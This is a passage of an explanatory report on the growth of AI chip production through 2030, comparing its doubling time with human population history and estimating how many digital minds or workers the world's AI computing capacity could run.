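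AI chip production may have less room to grow than the 12% figure suggests. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used TSMC's older 4- and 5-nanometre manufacturing processes, but Nvidia's Rubin generation uses the 3-nanometre process. AI chips will make up a larger share of demand for that process, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

### New plants and lithography machines

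The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the typical time to build a chip fabrication plant at three to five years. A plant started at the end of 2026 would therefore open between late 2029 and late 2031. Manufacturers can still add equipment to existing plants and finish those under construction, but decisions made after 2027 will have little effect on the supply of chips in 2030.

New plants also need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

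There is a good case for that view. As long as AI chips use a small part of advanced production, designers can get around a shortage of machines by taking capacity from phone chips. The calculation above suggests that this option runs out around 2030. After that, making more logic dies requires more lithography machines, which memory manufacturers also want in order to expand. Customers can pay ASML more, but they cannot turn to another supplier. In packaging, by contrast, a single manufacturer could increase its capacity almost fivefold in two years by installing more equipment.

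The date when lithography would become the main limit is still uncertain. Moving machines from phone chips to AI chips delays it, and so does any design that gets more computing out of each wafer. If finance or memory holds production back and AI's share of dies rises more slowly as a result, lithography would become the main limit after 2030, or not at all.

Dependence on so few suppliers also creates a risk that supply will be cut off. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) notes that TSMC does close to 90% of advanced packaging. Akimitsu argues that losing such an input is a greater threat than paying more for it, because each input is a small share of the final product's cost. War, an earthquake or an export ban could therefore reduce production no matter how much buyers could pay. Projections based on past growth leave out such events.

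### Electric power

Factories could still make chips during an electricity shortage, but customers would at first wait longer to run the chips they bought, and would eventually order fewer.

Patel estimated that America would add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Chip sales suggest a similar figure. Designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to June 2026, which would need about 22 gigawatts at the ratio OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 0.9 million per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. At that rate the American share would be about 16 gigawatts, though sales were still rising.

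People who see power as the binding limit can extrapolate from these numbers. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about 4x a year, so each gigawatt supported about a third more computing capacity every year. If that improvement continues, for chip production to grow 2.5x a year, the amount of new power added each year must be 1.9x the previous year's. Annual additions in the US would rise from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to about 250 gigawatts in 2030. The whole country now uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. Akimitsu points out that the grid cannot connect new supply quickly. Companies also have to order turbines far ahead, and have already put down deposits on turbines for 2029.

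Forecasters expect far less than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median expert forecast was for AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030, or about 35 gigawatts. That is less than two years of additions at Patel's 2026 pace. Either the experts' forecasts were much too low or they expected the construction boom to end soon.

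Patel nevertheless thinks that power will not be a problem in the United States. He estimates that renting a gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs roughly $10 billion a year. Electricity to run it all year at $100 per megawatt-hour would cost about $0.9 billion, or 9% of that rent, so a company could pay twice as much for power from its own generators without changing the price of computing much. Data centres are also quicker to build than chip plants. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

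For the next two or three years, Patel's case seems stronger. Electricity is so cheap relative to chips that its price won't stop companies from adding capacity, and they are adding it at record speed. The argument weakens as the quantities grow, because hundreds of gigawatts of turbines and transformers take time to build, however much companies pay. But if a shortage of memory or logic dies slows chip production before 2030, there won't be enough chips to need that much power.

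### Forecasts to 2030

The best argument for continued growth is that forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record. In August 2025, the market research firm Omdia (2025) expected sales of AI data-centre chips to rise from $207 billion that year to only $286 billion in 2030, which is growth of under 7% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, spending was $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $240 billion. At 68% growth a year, that rate would pass Omdia's 2030 figure in about four months. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 also rose, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

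Companies have also committed to buying far more. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. These commitments make a sudden stop in 2027 unlikely, although they extend over several years and companies can renegotiate contracts.

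A faster forecast has held up well. The AI 2027 scenario projected that the world's stock of AI computing capacity would grow 2.25x a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Starting from about 33 million in mid-2026, the stock now needs to grow only 2.1x a year to reach that total. If it grew 2.5x a year, it would reach about 130 million by then.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further and concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. This could hold even if world chip production grows more slowly than it does now because, as the report notes, big companies can sustain their growth by taking larger fractions of the world's AI chips, though this is another gain that can happen only once.

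The evidence favours growth of 2x to 2.5x a year through 2027, with memory as the main physical limit. From 2028 to 2030, growth seems more likely to slow than to continue at the present rate. Growth at 2.5x a year would require about $1 trillion a year of outside finance for the largest companies by 2028 and, soon afterwards, most of the world's output of advanced logic dies. Either requirement could prove achievable, but growth at that rate depends on meeting both.

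### AI that speeds up production

All of these limits depend on people continuing to build factories at roughly the usual speed. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that AI and robots could speed up production.

Today, adding machines without adding workers soon brings diminishing returns, because people have to install, operate and repair them. If AI could do the planning and robots the physical work, machines could build more machines without a larger human workforce. Suppose robots and factories worth $100 billion could produce $80 billion of new robots and factories in a year, while $10 billion wore out. The stock would then grow 70% a year, doubling about every 16 months, for as long as materials and energy lasted.

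That growth is rapid but steady. It would accelerate only if the machines also became more productive as their number grew. More chips could run more AI researchers, who might design better chips, robots and factories, and so speed up chip production. Each doubling would then take less time than the last, a pattern some economists also see in human history.

AI may have to speed up production for computing capacity to keep growing at its present rate. Epoch AI argues that once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI chips, continuing to increase their computing capacity 4x a year would require total capital expenditure to more than double every year. From a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Faster production would ease the physical limits on growth. It would also ease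 the financial limit, because it would increase the output from which investment comes.

One objection is that speeding up most of the work speeds up the whole by a smaller factor. Suppose a chip plant takes four years to build and AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast. The remaining 20% still takes almost ten months, so the whole job takes about 13 months, which is only 3.6 times as fast. The slow part could include permits, tests of new manufacturing processes and deliveries from a sole supplier. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that AI would then concentrate on whatever remained slow, but some of those delays depend on governments or on how long a physical process takes.

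The loop also has to start in industries that grow far more slowly than chip production. Robots need motors, metals and chips, and the factories that supply these parts and materials would have to expand first. Even if a fully automated economy's machines could copy themselves in a year, general industry would double more slowly than AI chip production has since 2024. Automation on that scale could keep chip production from slowing, but would not necessarily make it grow faster than it does now.

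Chip production shows no sign of the loop so far. Its growth has slowed since 2023, even as AI systems have become much more capable. The slowdown is weak evidence of what machines could do once they can replace most physical labour, which they cannot yet do. An early sign of the loop would be chip plants taking well under the current three to five years to build.

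## How fast the human population has doubled

The human population last doubled over the 48 years from 1974 to 2022, from 4 billion to 8 billion. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, roughly 60 times as fast. For most of history, human doubling times shrank as the population grew. In 1960, three researchers used that pattern to derive a formula in which the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow a few years later. Human population growth is useful for comparing speeds but is a poor model of chip production, because people produce more people, while chips come from factories that people have to pay for.

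### Before and after farming

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) lists estimates of the world population from one million BC to 1990. The doubling times in the last column are calculated from the growth between the two dates.

| Period | Population, millions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 300,000 BC | 0.125 to 1 | 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to 5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 16,000 years |
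| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 5 to 170 | 980 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | 1,130 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 to 900 | 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 117 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 79 years |
| 1950 to 1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 37 years |

Hunter-gatherers took roughly 200,000 years to double their numbers, and farmers took about 1,000. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* puts the population at about 4 million 12,000 years ago and its average growth from then until 1700 at only 0.04% a year, which is a doubling every 1,700 years.

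Doubling times lengthened in some periods. In Kremer's figures, the population grew slightly more slowly between AD 1 and 1500 than in the five thousand years before. It did not grow in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols invaded much of Asia, and it fell in the fourteenth, the century of the Black Death.

### From one billion to eight billion

The population reached 1 billion in about 1804, 2 billion in 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. The last three doublings took about 123, 47 and 48 years. Interpolating in Kremer's table also gives 1974 for 4 billion, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* notes that the United Nations put the eight-billionth person's arrival on 15 November 2022. The date for the first billion is less certain than these, as the World Economic Forum (2021) gives 1803 while Kremer's table implies about 1818.

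The human population's growth rate peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). A population growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, but the human population never doubled that fast because growth did not stay at its peak long enough.

The UN projects that the world's population will grow by 0.83% in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). At that rate, the population would double in 84 years, but the UN expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. On either projection, the population, which has already doubled from 4 to 8 billion, will not double again to 16 billion for at least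 a century.

The number of people added each year kept rising long after the growth rate peaked. According to Kremer's figures, the world gained about 67 million people a year in the 1960s and 88 million in the 1980s. In the year to October 2025, it gained 69 million. Population growth since the 1960s has been closer to linear than exponential, much like the growth of a stock of chips when annual production stays flat.

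### A formula that reaches infinity

In November 1960, when population growth was still speeding up, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They began with ordinary exponential growth, in which each person adds the same number of people per year regardless of population size. They argued that crowding lowers that number for most animals, but that a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster because humans can communicate and cooperate.

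They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k),

where a and k are constants. They fitted this law to 24 estimates of the world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found k = 0.99. Since that is almost exactly 1, a population twice as large grows about twice as fast. Solving the equation gives the population in year t:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

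As the year t approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the population N goes to infinity. The margin of error was five and a half years, so naming a day was a joke, as Kremer also assumed.

This is *hyperbolic* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas exponential growth always takes the same time to double. If we round the exponent to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until the predicted date of infinite population halves, so the next doubling always takes half the time left. With 100 years left, the next doubling takes 50 years, then 25, then 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years, because 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100.

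Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the same law as a growth rate proportional to N^B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date if B is positive. Von Foerster and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a B of about 1.

### How well the formula fitted

The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Napoleon could have used the population figures available in his day to predict the date to within 30 years.

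The fit is looser against Kremer's later collection of estimates, which the last column uses up to 1990. The two most recent figures come from the UN.

| Date | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1850 | 1.07 billion | 1.20 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
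| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8.0 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

For thirty years after 1960, the actual population was higher than the formula predicted. Umpleby published an article in 1987 called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than many demographers' projections, and that the population began to fall below the forecasts in about 1993.

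The formula forecast hyperbolic growth, which is more extreme than the exponential growth some news coverage described when the date passed in November 2026. An exponential forecast from 3 billion people in 1960, at the 2% growth of the early 1960s, would have reached about 11 billion by 2026, a third too high. The formula's figure for July 2026 was too high by a factor of almost 60, and its error was growing daily.

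The formula failed because it requires the growth rate to keep rising, and the rate fell. To match the formula, the population would have had to be growing 25% a year in November 2022. If a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, each of them would have had to give birth every year and nobody could have died. Human biology would therefore have stopped the trend by then at the latest.

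In fact it ended much earlier, because people chose to have smaller families. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that holding the population constant would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, perhaps heavy taxes on families with more than two children, but fertility halved in most of the world without one. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the model matched reality only until the demographic picture changed.

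### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues offered little economic reason why a larger population should grow faster, but Kremer supplied a reason in 1993. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and everyone can use it once it is made. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions.

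The model has three steps.

1. Output depends on technology A and population p, working a fixed amount of land: output = A × p^α, with α below 1. Doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles the food.
2. People multiply until output per person falls to the level at which births and deaths balance. The population that technology can support is then proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If land's share of output, 1 − α, is one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
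3. Technology improves at a rate g × p, because every person is a potential inventor.

Together these give a population growth rate of g × p/(1 − α), which is proportional to p, as in von Foerster and colleagues' law with k = 1. More people have more ideas, which increase food production, and the extra food supports more people.

Kremer tested this by comparing growth rates with population sizes in his table. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so presumably more people to begin with, had faster technological change.

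On the same line, growth would be 4.3% a year for today's 8.3 billion people, five times the actual rate. Kremer expected such a break and built it into a fuller version of the model. Population can't adjust instantly, so once technology improves fast enough, births fail to keep up and people become richer. Above a certain income, richer people have fewer children, so ideas and food keep increasing but no longer lead to more people.

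### Hanson's growth modes

Another reading of the same history is a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted such a sequence to world output, the value of all goods and services. For most of history output tracked population, because income per person hardly changed.

Hanson tried two ways of combining the modes. In one, he added them together. In the other, he let the old and new economies support or displace each other, so a transition could be gradual.

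| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple sum fits well only with a fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, that Hanson found hard to interpret. The second version doesn't need this term because it treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way, with the doubling time falling toward about six years. World output has not sped up in that way. By Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

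In the version with interaction, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson extrapolated that a further mode, if one came, might double the economy every one to three weeks. The extrapolation is based on three past speed-ups, including the change from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters, so it provides little evidence of how fast a future mode would be. Hanson called the suggestion weak in the December 2000 version of his paper.

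### Doubts about the early figures

Both accounts depend on population estimates for times when nobody took a census. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that most data from before the modern period are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepted that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued a long hyperbolic trend, and a single jump fitted the evidence at least as well.

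Agreement between the data sets is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they draw on the same estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 estimates for the period before 1500. Kremer used the same estimates, and Hanson's output series also builds on them.

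Doubling times calculated from Kremer's table depend heavily on his estimate of the population in AD 1. If the true population was 1.5 times his figure, the doubling time over the next 1,500 years was about 2,000 years, much longer than in the period before. If it was two-thirds of his figure, the doubling time was about 800 years, and growth was speeding up. An error of that size is plausible.

Replying to Garfinkel, the researcher Paul Christiano accepted that these figures were too noisy to use. He argued that discarding them removes evidence for both accounts, and that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks more like continuous acceleration than a few separate modes. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, thought the important issue was whether B is above zero, since a formula with a B of 0.5 also reaches infinity. He estimated B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, but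 allowed that growth may have sped up in episodes, all of which may be over.

None of this affects the doublings since 1800 or the slowdown since the 1960s, which are based on much better records. Plausible errors are also too small to remove the difference between hunters and farmers.

### Sixty times as fast

The human population doubled in 48 years, between 1974 and 2022. AI chip production doubles every nine months, about 64 times as fast. This ratio depends on which doubling times are used for population and computing.

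| Human population | Doubling time | Compared with nine months for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, 5000 BC to AD 1 | 980 years | 1,300 times as long |
| 1 to 2 billion | 123 years | 164 times |
| 4 to 8 billion | 48 years | 64 times |
| At the peak rate of the 1960s | 35 years | 47 times |
| At the rate of 2026 | 84 years | 112 times |

The world's computing capacity doubled about every 14 months between 1986 and 2007, by Hilbert and López's count. That was 41 times as fast as the most recent doubling of the human population, and it happened long before the AI boom.

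Part of the gap reflects the short lives of chips. At its 1974 to 2022 pace, the population doubles about one and a half times during a person's life expectancy of about 73 years. If a chip lasts five years, computing capacity doubles almost seven times during its life, at nine months per doubling. Measured in lifetimes, computing capacity grows about four times as fast as the population did, compared with 64 times in calendar years.

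The human doubling also lasted far longer than the chip trend has. The nine-month doubling rate describes less than three years of sales. Over 48 years, it would multiply computing capacity by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, and nobody could sustain it for anywhere near that long. Twice the computing capacity also isn't necessarily equivalent to twice as many people, since that depends on how much capacity a mind needs.

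### Do chips have a birth rate?

A population grows in proportion to its size because its members have the children:

change in population = (birth rate − death rate) × population.

A population with constant birth and death rates grows exponentially without anyone planning it. Chip production is the equivalent of births, but it depends on spending and performance per dollar, while the size of the existing stock directly affects only the losses. If half the people of every age disappeared overnight, about half as many babies would be born the next year. But factories could make as many AI chips as before even if half the world's stock disappeared, and buyers would probably want more.

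Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check of whether existing computing capacity sets the pace of production. The nearest equivalent of a birth rate is the capacity sold in a year divided by the capacity that existed at its start. That ratio was about 0.8 in 2022, 2.1 in 2023, 2.8 in 2024, 2.0 in 2025 and 1.6 in the year to June 2026. The early values are uncertain because the data omit some older chips. Even so, a ratio that more than triples in two years and then falls by over 40% is hard to explain if existing capacity sets the pace. Demand after the release of ChatGPT explains it easily. A constant ratio would not have proved that existing capacity sets the pace, since it would also appear if budgets grew steadily.

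The stock does have some influence on production, because companies rent out their chips or sell access to the models that run on them, and spend part of the revenue on more chips. So far this accounts for only part of the growth, since the largest buyers' investment has grown much faster than the cash from their businesses. Falling prices also weaken the link, because revenue stays the same if the stock doubles while the price of an hour's computing halves.

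### What would make the stock raise production

For chips to multiply as people do, a larger stock would have to produce more chips without larger budgets or workforces from outside. It is not enough for computing to help with some of the work. Suppose production depended equally on the existing stock and on everything else, such as factories, power and staff:

production = c × √(stock × other inputs),

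where c is a constant. If the other inputs grow 20% a year, the stock cannot keep growing 150% a year. As it gets ahead of the other inputs, each unit of stock adds less, and growth settles at 20%. The slower inputs set the pace even though computing does half the work.

Roodman's analysis of economic growth reaches a similar, more general result. Steady growth is possible when some input grows at a rate set outside the model. When output feeds back into every input, including technology, steady growth becomes practically impossible, and the economy tends either to accelerate or to shrink. Chip production today fits the first case, because its budgets, engineers and lithography machines all come from an economy that mostly grows a few percent a year.

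AI could change this if, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, machines began to build more machines. If doubling the stock of machines then more than doubled production, growth would be hyperbolic for as long as materials and energy allowed. Kremer's loop would run again with computers in place of people. The loop failed for humans because they had fewer children as they became richer, which would not happen with computers.

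The change would appear first in a small part of the economy. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. When the sector reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten.

### Lessons from the human slowdown

Von Foerster and colleagues' formula matched two thousand years of population estimates but failed within about 35 years. The trend in AI chip sales has a far shorter record. A good fit to past growth, whether exponential or hyperbolic, is therefore weak evidence for a projection over decades unless the cause of the growth will also persist.

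Growth can also slow without running into a physical limit. The human birth rate fell while food supplies kept increasing. Chip production could similarly slow because investors want fewer data centres, even if factories could make more chips. The annual increase in population kept rising for some twenty years after the growth rate peaked. Likewise, record additions to the stock of chips would not show that the stock was still growing at the same rate.

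The slowdown in population growth gives no reason to expect a slowdown in computing, or to predict when one would happen, because the two would have different causes. Parents had fewer children as they grew richer, whereas companies that earn more from computing have so far bought more of it. For the same reason, dividing the sixty years over which human population growth has slowed by 60 would not give the equivalent period for chips.

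Hanson observes that many processes within an economy grow much faster than the economy as a whole, but almost all of them slow down once its size limits them. Very rarely, one transforms the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match. If spending on AI infrastructure kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach the limit set by the size of the economy within about a decade.

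## Counting computing capacity as a population of minds

Doubling times show how much faster computing capacity grows than the human population. Predicting when it could run more minds than there are people also requires an estimate of how much computing one mind needs. If a mind needs 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could run about 66 million minds at once. If capacity keeps doubling every nine months, the number of minds it could run would exceed the human population in 2031. If a mind needs a thousand times as much computing, that would happen in 2039. Growth at this pace is doubtful through 2031, and impossible through 2039 without a much larger economy or cheaper chips.

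### From operations per second to minds

The conversion takes one line:

number of minds = capacity × share in use ÷ capacity per mind.

The number of minds that could run at the same moment is capacity times the share in use, divided by capacity per mind. Capacity is the combined peak rate of all the chips. The share in use is the part of that peak that goes into running minds, so it falls when chips do other work or wait for data. Capacity per mind is the number of operations per second that a mind needs to think at human speed.

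If the share in use stays the same,

growth factor of minds = growth factor of capacity × yearly gain in efficiency,

where a gain of 2x means that a mind needs half as much capacity as it did a year earlier. If capacity grows 2.5x a year and the capacity per mind halves, the number of minds grows 5x and doubles about every five months. A rising share in use also adds minds, but only until it reaches 100%. Going from 1% to 100% is worth about five years of growth at 2.5x.

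In 2016, AI Impacts converted its estimate of the capacity of all the world's computers into a number of human minds. The estimates it used for the human brain ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, with a median of 10^18. At the median, the world's computers could have run 200 to 1,500 minds as efficient as a human's, adding at most 0.00002% to the world's population. Combining the highest estimate of computer capacity with the lowest estimate for the brain gave about 50 million minds. The opposite combination gives far less than one.

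AI Impacts' price for computing is doubtful. If the actual price were a tenth of that figure, the median estimate of the brain's computing capacity would give 750 to 15,000 minds. This tenfold correction is small compared with the range of brain estimates, which differ by a factor of 300 billion.

### When minds would outnumber people

The same calculation with the 2026 stock of AI chips goes as follows.

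1. Designers had sold about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. At about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second each, that is 6.6 × 10^22 operations per second.
2. At 10^15 operations per second per mind, this is enough for 66 million minds.
3. The 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 are 126 times as many, and 126 is almost exactly seven doublings.
4. Seven doublings of nine months take a little over five years.

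Human population growth over those years would delay the date by about two weeks. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing capacity. The last column uses the doubling time the stock would approach if spending on chips stayed flat.

| Operations per second per mind | Minds in mid-2026 | Doublings needed | Crossing date, doubling every 9 months | Crossing date, doubling every 21 months |
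|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 2.2 billion | 1.9 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10^15 | 66 million | 7.0 | 2031 | 2038 |
| 10^18 | 66,000 | 16.9 | 2039 | 2056 |
| 10^25 | Less than one | 40.2 | 2056 | 2096 |

A thousandfold difference in estimates of the brain's computation moves the date by ten doublings, or seven and a half years at nine months each. This is a fair reply to people who reject the exercise because nobody knows what the brain computes, but it depends on the doublings continuing at that pace. At 21 months each, ten doublings take more than 17 years. If production stayed at about 20 million H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at 100 million. That would support 200 million minds at 10^15 operations per second, and fewer than 7 billion even on the lowest brain estimate, so minds would never outnumber people.

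For computing capacity to keep growing 2.5x a year, spending would have to rise about fifteenfold by the 2031 date. The trend could not continue until 2039, because spending would exceed world output in about 2036. If the capacity needed per mind halved every year, the crossings would come in 2029 and 2033 instead of 2031 and 2039.

The example also assumes that every AI chip runs minds at full speed and does nothing else. If only 1% of peak capacity went to minds, the 2031 date would move to 2036. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

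### Shiller's scenarios to 2050

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the most detailed projection. It defines a digital mind by five observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system need not have all five, and Shiller leaves open whether any such system is conscious.

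Shiller uses the conversion above in one of the paper's two methods, combining five scenarios for the world's AI computing capacity with several values for the share in use and the capacity per mind. The scenarios differ in how far performance per dollar and spending rise above their 2025 levels before they plateau. The last two columns give the number of minds if 0.1% of capacity runs them.

| Scenario | Rise in performance per dollar | Rise in spending | Capacity in 2050, operations per second | Minds at 10^15 each | Minds at 1.4 × 10^12 each |
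|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | None | None | 1.0 × 10^23 | 103,000 | 74 million |
| Rather conservative | 4x | 3x | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2 million | 1.4 billion |
| Moderate | 16x | 10x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33 million | 23 billion |
| Rather optimistic | 64x | 25x | 4.0 × 10^26 | 397 million | 284 billion |
| Highly optimistic | 512x | 50x | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 billion | 2.2 trillion |

The 10^15 figure comes from a 2020 survey of brain estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The smaller figure is the computing power that Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, needs to process 100 tokens a second. Shiller thinks existing models are a better guide than brains because future AI systems are unlikely to copy biology. Small models can already do many things no animal can, and they are probably far from the best possible models of their size. Using Llama-2 7B as the benchmark instead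 of the brain estimate raises every count about 700-fold.

Shiller allows the share in use to be anything from 0.001% to 10%, and considers the range up to 0.1% most plausible. Many chips will sit idle, and much of the rest may run tools with no personality or goals. He admits that the limits of the full range "aren't particularly principled", and the result varies by a factor of 10,000 between them.

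The capacity scenarios look slow for the near term. If the stock kept growing 2.5x a year, it would reach about 2.6 × 10^24 8-bit operations per second by mid-2030, more than twice Shiller's highly optimistic figure for that year. Counting 16-bit operations instead narrows the gap, but the trend still gives the higher figure. The comparison is of little use for 2050, since nobody expects growth of 2.5x a year to last that long.

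Shiller's other method starts from demand, estimating how many people would adopt each possible use, such as virtual friends, tutors, employees and robot pets. The median total is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. Adding up the high estimates for every use gives 91 billion in 2050.

The capacity method counts minds running at the same moment, while the demand method counts minds used over a year, most of which are idle at any given time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, so the chips needed to run one mind continuously could serve 28 virtual friends. A virtual researcher might run nonstop and think ten times as fast as a person. It would then need as much capacity as 280 virtual friends, if both models were the same size.

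Shiller concludes that computing capacity is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. People want only so many digital friends and tutors, however cheap they become, but research could use almost any number of digital minds.

### Counting workers by their output

Language models don't imitate brains operation by operation, so some researchers count workers by the text they produce. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI did this in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, and divided this by the number of tokens that match a person's working day. They had two ways to estimate that number:

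- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. This gives 80 million digital workers.
- On software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had timed with human programmers, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work. An eight-hour day then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Those workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have used them to replace 7 million human workers.

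The same chips would support only about 100,000 minds at 10^15 operations per second each, roughly a seventieth of the article's 7 million workers. Epoch AI puts the difference at 500-fold. That figure fits the "tens of millions" of workers in the article's summary better than the 7 million, and may be left over from an earlier draft. Either way, the brain-based example could greatly understate how many workers the chips can replace on tasks that suit language models, because a model can write a page of routine code without doing anything like what a programmer's brain does in that time.

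Estimates for the whole world vary even more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open language model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it had 128,000. At 240,000 tokens per working day, that is enough for 180 million to 7 billion workers. If a day's work takes 8 million tokens, as it sometimes did for GPT-5, the low end falls to 5 million. Agents' requests are long, so the lower output better indicates how many could work as employees.

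*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a far lower figure of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes each worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 a second for 160 hours. One of its three methods divides the roughly $90 billion a year that AI providers earned by the price of one worker's tokens. This method measures how much AI work people buy, which may be much less than the chips could do.

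Peak speed overstates the work that chips do. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. It assumed that OpenAI's chips run at 5% to 30% of peak operations in everyday service. At those rates, the worked example's 66 million minds fall to between 3 million and 20 million, and the crossing date comes one to three years later.

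AI 2027 avoids part of this problem by counting its AI research agents by memory bandwidth instead of operations per second. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a given model was growing 3.4x a year. The number that companies processed was growing about 10x a year. Smaller or more efficient models and busier chips must account for the difference, though Epoch AI doesn't know the average size of the models in use.

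### Research effort by machines and people

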